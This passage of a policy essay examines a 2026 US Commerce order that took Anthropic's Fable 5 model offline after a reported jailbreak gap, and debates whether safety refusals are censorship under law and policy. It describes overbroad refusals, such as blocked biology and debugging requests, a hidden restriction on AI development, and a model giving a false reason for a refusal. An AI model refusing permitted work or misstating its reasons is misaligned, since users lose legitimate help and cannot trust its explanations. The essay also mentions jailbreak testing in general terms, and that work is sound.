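That worry would justify an urgent investigation more easily than a worldwide ban. The order was also too broad for the stated danger. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. An order meant to keep out users such as Chinese intelligence officers therefore also cut off British bank clerks.

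Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Members asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and said the government had made its own assessment. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing group for AI, had done that work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

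If Anthropic reports CAISI's opinion correctly, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. They may have reached that opinion only after the order, and a strong safeguard can still have a gap. Outsiders can't easily check this, because officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

### Whether using a model is an export

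Export-control specialists also doubted that Lutnick had the power to issue the order. He used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to notify one company privately that it needs a license. He also cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

The difficulty, according to the essay in Harvard Law Review, is that inside the United States the rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, which usually means handing over something like source code. A person who uses Fable 5 gets answers to questions but never sees the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The department has treated ordinary cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another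 model on the answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself complains about. But the department has said that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter on June 18, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law prescribes, whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Kessler told the committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that an order issued by this kind of letter didn't need it.

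Not knowing what would satisfy the department may have mattered more to Anthropic than the exact meaning of "release." A company that doesn't know which test it failed can't fix just that fault, and since it loses customers every extra day it is offline, it has a reason to make its filter stricter than anyone has asked. Anthropic at least knew which gap had caused the trouble, and trained its new classifier to close it.

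### SpeechMap's claim about the filters

In *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, SpeechMap argues that the episode changed the nature of Fable 5's filters more than what they block. Before June 12, Anthropic could loosen a filter whenever it liked. By July 1, the government had reviewed the cyber filter as a condition of the model's return, and Lutnick had announced that his office worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" it. SpeechMap concludes that the cyber filter is now effectively regulation, and that the company can't meaningfully loosen it even if it wants to.

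The legal scholar Jack Balkin uses "digital prior restraint" for cases in which governments press private companies to block speech on their networks. SpeechMap's essay extends this idea to refusals by a model, using the term "algorithmic prior restraint." By the essay's account, nobody in the Fable 5 case set out to restrict speech. Amazon reported a fault, the government reacted to a briefing, and Anthropic repaired its product, but together they changed a limit on what people can discuss with the model, and no one is accountable for the change.

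SpeechMap finds the biology filter even more troubling because nobody outside can tell whose choice it is. Three histories fit the public record:

- The government made no demands about biology.
- It would have made some, but Anthropic's filter already satisfied it.
- It made demands privately, and nothing visible changed because the filter already complied.

SpeechMap goes too far in saying that no request for government records could tell these apart. A private demand would probably have left emails, notes or witnesses, and a court or a congressional committee might find them. It is much harder to find out what officials would have demanded if the filter had been weaker, since they may never have discussed it.

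### What happened to the filters afterwards

The claim that Anthropic can't loosen the cyber filter implies a prediction, and later events allow a fairly direct test of it.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Government's publicly known part |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with broad cyber and biology filters | Officials tested the safeguards before launch |
| July 1 | Stricter cyber classifier | Commerce negotiated and approved the model's return |
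| August 7 | Biology fallbacks fall by about 85% in company tests | Anthropic's announcement mentions none |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, and cyber interventions fall by about 60% per session in Claude Code | Anthropic's announcement mentions none for this change |
| September 1 | Anthropic announces special access to Mythos 5.1 for biologists | Anthropic developed the program with the government |

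Anthropic loosened the cyber filter two months after the government approved it, so SpeechMap's prediction was wrong as stated. The change was substantial. Amazon's report was about finding software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic now lets every Fable 5.1 user look for them in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where it thinks the work is more often done to attack systems.

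Anthropic had commercial reasons to loosen the filter. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models says his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Customers could evidently still influence the filter after the government became involved.

A weaker version of SpeechMap's claim may still be true, that Anthropic needs the government's consent to loosen the filter, even if it can get it. When Fable 5 returned, the company promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. If it kept that promise, officials probably saw Fable 5.1's looser filter in advance and could have objected. In its September announcement, Anthropic gives reasons for the change and describes tests by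 outside organizations, but it doesn't say whether anyone in government approved, so the public doesn't know whether Anthropic can loosen the filter on its own.

The biology filter's original ban on questions about mitochondria was probably Anthropic's own decision, as the company presented it in August. If officials had privately insisted on blocking nearly all biology, they must have changed their minds by the August revision, or Anthropic would have been defying them five weeks after the government let its model back on the market. Such defiance seems unlikely. Officials may nonetheless want the narrower block on virology and toxicology, which remains.

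The government's influence is easier to see in who is allowed to bypass the filters. It helped design the biology access program, and in September only American organizations could use Mythos 5.1, while Anthropic discussed with officials whether to admit others. A biologist in Lagos may care more about who is eligible than about where the classifier's threshold is set.

### What SpeechMap wants disclosed

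SpeechMap asks companies to label every refusal as a refusal, with a reason and the name of the model that answered. It also wants them to publish refusal rates by topic and version, so that people can see when a limit changes without running their own tests. Its most important demand is a public record of what a government asked for, which official asked, under what authority and by what standard.

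Anthropic had met part of this by early July, when it published a detailed list of cyber tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. SpeechMap's complaint that the boundary is invisible is therefore too strong for cybersecurity. But the list doesn't show whether any item came from Commerce, as a record of demands would.

There was at least one legitimate reason for secrecy here, though SpeechMap sees none. Publishing a demand to close a gap before it is fixed would tell attackers where to look. That justifies only a delay. By June 30, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the reported technique, and it described the Amazon report in general terms without revealing the method. Lutnick could have published his conditions the same day.

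A published standard for judging gaps would also help. Anthropic proposed one with several other companies and asked the government for comments. It rates a jailbreak on how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A zero on the first criterion ends the assessment, and the finding is classed as informational. By Anthropic's account of its own tests, the Amazon finding would have scored zero or close to it. The proposal therefore suits Anthropic, but it would also have forced the government to say which part of the rating it disputed.

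### EFF's objection

EFF objects to the order itself, regardless of what later happened to the filters. It argues that people need access to advanced software to speak and exchange knowledge, so an export control on a language model restricts expression much as the old controls on encryption did. It thinks such controls are especially easy to abuse when one official imposes them without clear and fair standards. EFF also complains that the treatment was unequal, because other companies' models with similar hacking abilities faced only the voluntary testing scheme.

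The comparison with encryption is imperfect. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish his own program and a paper about it, whereas Anthropic sells answers over the internet and doesn't publish Fable 5's code or weights. So the government could argue that it was regulating a powerful service, not a publication.

But the people who lost access included novelists, students and lawyers who had no interest in exploits. On June 23 a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing in part that Fable 5 and its outputs are "informational materials," which Congress has protected from certain trade sanctions. The argument isn't straightforward, because that protection belongs to a different law from the one Lutnick used. Still, "informational materials" fits most people's use of a chatbot better than the government's description of the model as a technology that might serve foreign spies.

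The human rights test described earlier leads to a similar objection. National security is a legitimate aim, but the order does poorly on legality and necessity. Specialists disagreed about whether the export rules covered access to a model, and a gap in one filter led to the loss of the whole model. Anthropic chose the total shutdown, but Lutnick's order took effect immediately, and the company couldn't carry it out more narrowly.

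### When the law blames the state for a private decision

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a user who objects to a filter has to show that the government is responsible for it. The Supreme Court has explained most of what that requires in three cases.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island had unconstitutionally censored books through a commission that had no power to ban them. The state had created the commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. After a police officer came by to ask what he had done about the lists, the distributor stopped supplying the books. He could legally have ignored the lists, but the Court reasoned that people don't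 lightly ignore thinly veiled threats from officials.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York. The NRA claimed she had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. An official may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use the power of her office to coerce them into punishing it for its views. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's authority, her wording and tone, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

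*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) is the hardest of the three for users. Federal officials had repeatedly urged social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Two states and five users sued, and lost by six votes to three. The majority held that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that particular officials had caused the removal of their posts or were likely to cause more removals, so it didn't decide whether the officials had gone too far. The companies had their own reasons to enforce their rules, and had started doing so before much of the pressure. Someone who wants a court to stop the pressure must also show that stopping it would help, but a company may well keep a rule it now believes in after the pressure stops.

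### The three cases applied to Fable 5

Coercion is easy to find in the Fable 5 case. Lutnick issued a binding order and mentioned criminal penalties, whereas the Rhode Island commission hinted at prosecution. Sacks said openly that the order would end when Anthropic fixed the problem. If a court accepts that the model's answers are speech, which remains unsettled, it could plausibly hold the government responsible for the July classifier.

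That wouldn't make the classifier unconstitutional. In *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, officials disliked what certain people published or stood for. Here, officials were worried about attacks on computers. According to SpeechMap, the law on government pressure doesn't apply when speech isn't the target. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because American courts can also examine a restriction that depends on the content of speech when the government's motive is harmless. In *Holder*, the Supreme Court demanded a strong justification for a ban on teaching skills to terrorist groups, but upheld the ban. The government would probably have a good chance of defending a narrow block on exploits, but it would have more trouble defending the blocking of debugging requests.

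The case would look different if the order was really a punishment. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and a court had temporarily stopped those sanctions. If Lutnick acted for the same reason, *Vullo* would apply quite directly, since the government would be using its regulatory power against a company for its public position. But the controls ended within three weeks, once Anthropic had a new classifier, which fits Sacks's explanation better than retaliation. It is still suspicious that the order singled out one company, though Fable 5 was also newer and, without its safeguards, more capable than the models the order didn't cover.

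A programmer who sued in July over a blocked debugging request would have had better evidence than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*: a named official, a dated order, and a company that said it had trained the new classifier while working closely with the government. She would still have had to show that this classifier, rather than the wide safety margin Anthropic had chosen before launch, blocked her request. The looser filter in September might have ended her problem before a court could rule on it.

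A biologist would have almost no case, because Anthropic had its own reasons for the biology filter, adopted it before the order and has never said that officials required it. The untraceable demands that worry SpeechMap are also a practical obstacle under *Murthy*, because nobody can challenge a demand without tracing it.

Anthropic was in the best position to sue, because the letter was addressed to it. But it needed the same officials to lift the controls, and soon afterwards it needed their agreement on who could use Mythos. A company in that situation has good reasons to negotiate, even if it thinks it would win in court. The foreigners the order named are in the worst position to sue, since the First Amendment generally doesn't protect them when they are outside the United States.

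### Four degrees of involvement

Governments can influence a model's refusals in ways much milder than an order.

Voluntary testing is the weakest form of government involvement. Officials test a model before release and tell its developer what they find, and the developer decides what to do. On paper, the June executive order follows this approach. But testing is voluntary only if a company can decline it without expecting something worse, and Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't take the voluntary route. SpeechMap quotes a former White House adviser who called the scheme a de facto licensing regime.

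The EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply and covers help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Neither law specifies which questions a model must refuse, and neither comes with anything like China's banks of test questions. A company could partly reduce the same risks without refusals, by vetting its users or leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data.

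Anthropic's compliance plan for both regimes has two levels of cyber risk, and the company places Mythos 5.1 in the lower one. It says it still chose to add safeguards because the model performed so strongly in tests. At least part of the cyber filter therefore seems to go beyond what the company thinks the plan requires, so these duties may not fully explain it.

A government's request to limit a release may have less legal force than a statute, but it is stronger in practice. On June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of vetted partners, because the administration had asked it to. According to SpeechMap, the government approved the partners. OpenAI said that this shouldn't become the normal way to release a model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief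 executive, Sam Altman, said the process isn't quite what the company considers optimal. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best model overnight.

A direct order like Lutnick's is the strongest form of government involvement. The table shows the level of involvement at which each definition of censorship begins to apply.

| Definition | Where it begins to apply |
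|---|---|
| All selection is censorship: new censorship theory | Before any government involvement |
| Anyone can censor on purpose: Cohen and Cohen | Before any government involvement, when a company blocks requests by its own choice |
| Anyone can censor for certain reasons: Messina | Also before, when a company blocks answers because it thinks them dangerous |
| Only states censor | At legal duties, if a company can meet them only by refusing; at requested limits, if there is a threat behind the request; otherwise at a direct order |
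| The target must be ideas or viewpoints | At none of the four, unless officials aim at opinions |
| The label means that the wrong people decided: Schauer | At voluntary testing for people who distrust officials, and before that for people who distrust companies |

Only the state-only definition depends much on how hard the government pushes. People who use it have to find out what officials said to a company, which is often harder when they made a request than when they gave an order. Lutnick's letter reached reporters within days, and soon members of Congress were asking about it and at least one company had sued. OpenAI itself announced the request about GPT-5.6. If it had postponed the launch and blamed technical problems, people who think only states can censor would have had no reason to suspect government involvement.

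## What the word "censorship" does in policy

People who argue about whether a restriction is censorship are often arguing about who has to prove their case. Most people who see a restriction as censorship expect its supporters to show that it is necessary, but if they saw it as a safeguard, they would expect its critics to show that removing it would be safe.

### One law under two names

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would require AI companies to block help with pathogen engineering, which means changing a virus or bacterium so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or resists treatment.

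If the legislature treats mandatory refusals as censorship, the law's supporters must show that models give attackers help they couldn't find elsewhere, and that a block would keep it from them even though open-weight models exist. They must also explain why a narrower measure, such as making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, wouldn't be enough. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, which doesn't help the supporters' case, and the law fails.

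Now suppose the law is already in force and everyone calls it a safeguard. A virologist who wants to repeal it has to show that models without the block wouldn't help anyone start an epidemic. She can't use the trial to show this either, because it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit and didn't test experts or newer models. So the law stays, and the legislature has reached opposite results on the same evidence.

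Timing explains some of the difference, since people usually demand more from whoever wants a change. But the label can have this effect before any law exists. If companies already block the material, supporters of a law can say it only keeps a safeguard in place, while opponents call it a new ban.

Some invented numbers show when the burden of proof matters. Say that the law costs $50 million a year in delayed research and that an engineered epidemic would cost $1 trillion. The law is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of such an epidemic by more than

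$50 million / $1 trillion = 1/20,000.

Suppose one expert thinks the law lowers the chance by 1 in 1,000 and another thinks 1 in a million. Nobody can show whether the true figure is above or below 1 in 20,000, so whichever side has to prove its case loses. If the experts agreed that the figure was at least 1 in 5,000, the law would pass under either name.

A legislator could ignore the burden of proof and average the two experts' estimates. If she finds them equally credible, the expected reduction is about 1 in 2,000, ten times the reduction needed to justify the law. Nearly all of that comes from the more frightened expert's estimate. Critics can fairly object that averaging lets one alarming guess justify almost any restriction aimed at a catastrophic risk. Defenders can reply that ignoring the guess would be worse if it were right.

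There are decent reasons for putting the burden of proof on either side. Supporters of a restriction could be asked to prove their case because people who can't get an answer find it hard to show what they would have done with it, and because officials are likely to face more blame for an epidemic than for a late vaccine. The reason to put the burden on opponents instead is the "disparity of risk" that persuaded Judge Warren in the hydrogen bomb case, since a legislature can repeal a needless restriction but can't reverse an epidemic.

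Lawmakers could also divide the burden of proof by making companies show that the danger is real, since companies have the test results and usage records, and then asking critics to propose a narrower rule that would work as well. They could also give the restriction an end date, so that its supporters have to make their case again. For example, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget director's guidance to federal agencies on buying language models, expires after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

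### American rules for companies

Since 2025, American officials have used the terms "censorship" or "ideological" bias in several policy documents about AI. Most of these documents don't mention safety refusals, so their effect on refusals depends on how one reads a few phrases.

Vought's guidance carries out *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The order covers only models that federal agencies buy, and it doesn't use the word "censorship." Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them. One of Trump's examples is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, although it did so for people of other races.

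A biology filter that blocks everyone who asks how to grow a virus doesn't treat people unequally in this way. The order also requires models to be truthful when users want facts, but a refusal isn't a false statement. The order doesn't exempt or forbid safety refusals, and an agency virologist might still object that a model that won't discuss viruses fails to prioritize "scientific inquiry," which the order also requires.

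The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, went further in July 2026 with a proposed policy statement on AI companies generally. The FTC (2026) said companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's answers to achieve "undisclosed ideological objectives." According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), this could include avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. Under the proposal, a company's motive is irrelevant, and the company can comply by telling users clearly and prominently what it is doing.

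According to Spencer Fane, the FTC doesn't object to preventing cyberattacks or blocking illegal content. This is the clearest exemption for safety refusals in any of the American texts. It may not cover biology refusals, because the summary doesn't mention biology and a vaccine researcher's question isn't illegal content. But Fable 5 shows a notice when its biology filter is triggered, so it would be hard to argue that Anthropic is deceiving anyone.

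Fable 5's original hidden restriction on AI development would have been a much better target for the proposal. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that the FTC would not accept disclosure buried in terms of service, so a paragraph in a long system card probably wouldn't be enough either. The restriction wasn't obviously ideological, but the firm reads the proposal as covering any goal that users didn't ask for and wouldn't expect.

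PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reports that the FTC has no test to distinguish deliberate steering from an honest mistake. Comments on the agency's proposal closed on July 31, and it had not since finalized the proposal or said when it would.

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill in March 2026 meant to protect conservatives, among others, from censorship. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes outside audits "to prevent discrimination based on political affiliation." A filter that blocks exploits for everyone should pass such an audit. The draft would also create a separate program to test advanced models for risks such as "weaponization by adversaries," so Blackburn evidently regards political bias and dangerous abilities as different problems.

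Other parts of the draft might well increase refusals. Developers would have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and people could sue them over defective designs. Three months before Blackburn released this draft, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) warned that the liability rules in her bill would force all but the largest technology companies to ban lawful speech in advance to avoid lawsuits. A company that fears a lawsuit over a dangerous answer, but not over a wrongful refusal, has a reason to refuse more requests.

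### American rules for states

If a state passed the pathogen law, the law could conflict with a second order, which Trump signed in December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a national framework under which "censorship is prevented," but doesn't define the word. The sections with practical effect use different language, directing the Commerce Secretary to identify state laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs." A Justice Department task force can challenge state AI laws in court, and states whose laws the administration considers onerous can lose some federal broadband money.

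Read literally, the order covers the pathogen law, because an accurate method for making a virus spread between people is a truthful output and the law would make a company replace it with a refusal. But Trump objected to his main example, a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, because it might force models to produce false results, and a refusal withholds true information without stating anything false. The order protects some kinds of state law from the planned framework, including child safety laws. Catastrophic risk isn't on that list, though the last item is other topics still to be determined.

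The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a set of proposals to Congress, is a more serious threat to the pathogen law. It would stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that "would be lawful if performed without AI." A student may lawfully read a published paper on how a virus spreads, or ask a professor to explain it. If a state required models to refuse to give the same explanation, the student could say that the state had burdened a lawful activity. The state would reply that the burden was not undue, and they would argue about whether the restriction was necessary without either side mentioning censorship.

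Blackburn's draft would also override state laws on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risk, according to the National Law Review. That would remove a state duty to refuse but leave companies free to refuse.

### Pressure from officials

The White House proposals have a section on censorship. Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026) explains it as a response to conservatives who say technology companies are biased against them, which the companies deny. Yet both recommendations in the section restrain the federal government, not companies.

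One recommendation is that Congress stop the government from coercing AI providers "to ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas." The other would let Americans seek redress when an agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or "dictate the information provided by" the platform. The redress proposal isn't limited to partisan or ideological motives.

This difference would have mattered three months later, when Commerce Secretary Lutnick forced Fable 5 offline. If his motive was national security, the recommendation against coercion wouldn't apply. But a programmer whose debugging questions the new classifier blocked might have used the redress proposal, arguing that the Commerce Department had helped dictate what the model could tell her. The same White House document calls for agencies to plan for the national security risks of advanced models in consultation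 with their developers. Congress would have to decide at what point such consultation amounts to dictating what a model can tell users.

Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) described the redress proposal as ironic, because the administration had recently tried to compel certain outputs from Anthropic and punished it for refusing. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, nonetheless welcomed the section and said Congress should protect developers and users from government coercion.

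Congressional investigators had already been looking for such coercion by the Biden administration. In March 2025, Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The committee lists the letters as requests about "Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies." Jordan asked for all the companies' communications with the administration about content moderation and suppression, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

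The document request is broad enough to include an email about a bioweapons filter, but it doesn't forbid the filter. It could even help people who think only states can censor, because they need to know whether officials threatened a company or merely advised it. But Jordan's title states the answer before the companies have produced the evidence.

Jordan did much the same a year later with European governments. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), he reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that the committee's subpoenas cover communications with "foreign censors," among them the European Commission. European law requires the makers of the most capable models to reduce severe risks. If a Commission official wrote to OpenAI about biological weapons, Jordan's wording would make her a censor regardless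 of the letter's content.

The table shows whom each text would restrain.

| Text | A company's own safety refusals | A state law that requires refusals | Federal pressure for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 order | Only in models that agencies buy, and only if the refusal is ideological | Not covered | Not covered |
| December 2025 order | Not covered | Open: depends on whether a refusal "alters" a truthful output | Not covered |
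| March 2026 White House proposals | Not covered | Overridden if it unduly burdens a lawful activity | Open: the redress proposal might cover it |
| Blackburn's draft | Only if they discriminate by political affiliation | Overridden if it governs catastrophic risk from the most advanced models | Not mentioned in her summary |
| FTC proposal | Cyber refusals allowed; biology open, but a clear notice helps | No excuse for misleading users | Not covered |
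| House inquiry | Not covered | Not covered | Asks companies for their records of it |

None of these texts would clearly stop a company from running a broad biology filter that it discloses to users. Trump's adviser David Sacks calls Fable 5's refusals censorship, but the administration's measures against censorship and bias would still allow most of those refusals.

### Who gets called a censor

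The FTC proposal came out of an order meant to prevent censorship, but its opponents call it censorship. In *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort*, the media advocacy group Free Press accuses the agency of serving "the Trump White House's censorship goals" by making itself the judge of what AI may say. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not install itself as "the arbiter of truth."

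These critics are using roughly the state-only definition, while many of the conservatives the FTC wants to help are complaining about companies. Both could be right, because a company might suppress opinions it dislikes, and a government agency that punished it might then suppress opinions the agency dislikes. Schauer's account fits the wider pattern, since Jordan accuses the Biden administration and Brussels of censorship, and Free Press accuses the Trump administration. The Chinese government published its rules for chatbots as a security standard.

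In its comments to the FTC, the ACLU (2026), an American civil liberties group, more usefully distinguishes between uses of AI models that the First Amendment protects as speech or editorial activity and uses that it does not. On that approach, a rule about political essays could be unconstitutional while a rule about breaking into computers was not, even if both applied to the same model. It would still be hard to decide whether explaining an exploit is a protected use.

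Specialists blocked by the filters often complain without using the word "censorship", although some security researchers did apply it to GitHub in 2021. Security researcher Valentina Palmiotti complained about blocked work, and open-model researcher Nathan Lambert complained about secrecy. A company can respond to both complaints without defining censorship.

### Two kinds of fault in official tests

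CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing group, has distinguished between political control and misuse when evaluating Chinese models. In an evaluation of several DeepSeek models published in September 2025, its testers used a common jailbreak to get the most secure one to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI reported separately that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

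DeepSeek thus did badly in one test because it answered, and in the other because of the content of its answers. A single score for how "restricted" a model is would have hidden this, because a model can comply too readily with both criminals and a government. CAISI's approach supports the view that the two faults need different measurements.

But its political figure counts the narratives a model repeats, not the questions it refuses. A model that said nothing about Tiananmen would repeat no Party narratives about it. Neither figure measures wrongful safety refusals, so an American model that blocked every question about mitochondria could do very well on both. A government that wants to know whether safeguards are too strict as well as too weak would have to add a set of harmless requests, as RefusalBench does.

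### Proposals that depend on the definition

The effect of a law that barred AI companies from censoring lawful content would depend on how "censor" was defined. Exploit code is usually lawful, so on Messina's definition the law would forbid Anthropic's exploit filter. If censorship has to target ideas or viewpoints, the law wouldn't affect the filter. If only states can censor, it wouldn't cover any refusal that a company chose for itself. Legislators could all vote for the law while expecting different results, and a court would have to decide which definition applied.

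An exemption for safety would shift the dispute from the meaning of "censorship" to the meaning of "safety." A broad exemption would protect Claude's refusals of political flyers and DeepSeek's refusal to discuss Liu Xiaobo, since avoiding harm was a stated reason in both cases. A narrow exemption could name particular harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer without permission. It would not protect the flyer refusals, but it could still protect refusing a vaccine researcher's question because the question resembles a weapon maker's.

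The word "ideological" causes similar trouble. The FTC argues that its authority overrides state laws that force companies to mislead users for ideological reasons. Spencer Fane warns that a later administration could use the same reasoning against state laws it dislikes for the opposite reasons. Supporters of this power should therefore consider whether they would still want it after losing an election.

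### Proposals that do not

A rule that makes companies report their refusals can avoid the word "censorship", but it has to define "refusal", which isn't trivial. The reports should count requests that a classifier blocks, requests that the model declines to answer and requests that fall back to a weaker model, preferably in separate columns. Companies can record all of these events, and people who disagree about censorship can still agree on whether they happened.

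Raw refusal rates can mislead, however. Suppose a model gets 10,000 requests, of which 1,000 concern biology, and blocks all the biology requests. Its refusal rate is 10%. If half of the biologists give up, it blocks 500 of 9,500 requests, and the rate falls to about 5% although the filter hasn't changed. Companies would therefore also need to test every version on the same set of harmless requests, ideally written by outsiders. The results would help whichever side had the burden of proof in the dispute over the pathogen law, since hardly anyone now knows how much legitimate work such filters delay.

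Giving a reason for a refusal doesn't require a definition of censorship either. The reason has to be accurate, and Claude's false explanation for refusing the Erdogan flyer shows that a model can't be trusted to supply it. A notice stating which classifier was triggered, and for which category, would be more reliable.

A state that required such reports might face its own challenge. Trump's December order directs the Commerce Secretary to look for state laws that violate the First Amendment by making AI companies disclose information. It also directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a federal disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state ones. A federal standard could include refusal figures, but the order doesn't require it to.

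Vought's guidance comes closest to putting this kind of disclosure into practice. Before buying a model, agencies must get its acceptable-use policy and technical summary. They may also ask which types of output its safety filters restrict and whether a reseller has added classifiers. They can ask for all this without deciding whether a filter is a safeguard or a form of censorship. But the guidance doesn't require anyone to publish the answers.

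Agencies may also ask what a developer changed to comply with "any regulation from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government." That covers rules made in Beijing, Brussels or California, but not in Washington, so Anthropic wouldn't have to disclose the classifier it trained to satisfy the Commerce Department. Removing the federal exception wouldn't be enough, because Lutnick used an order and private negotiations, and the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 without issuing a regulation. The question would have to cover requests from any government, legally binding or not.
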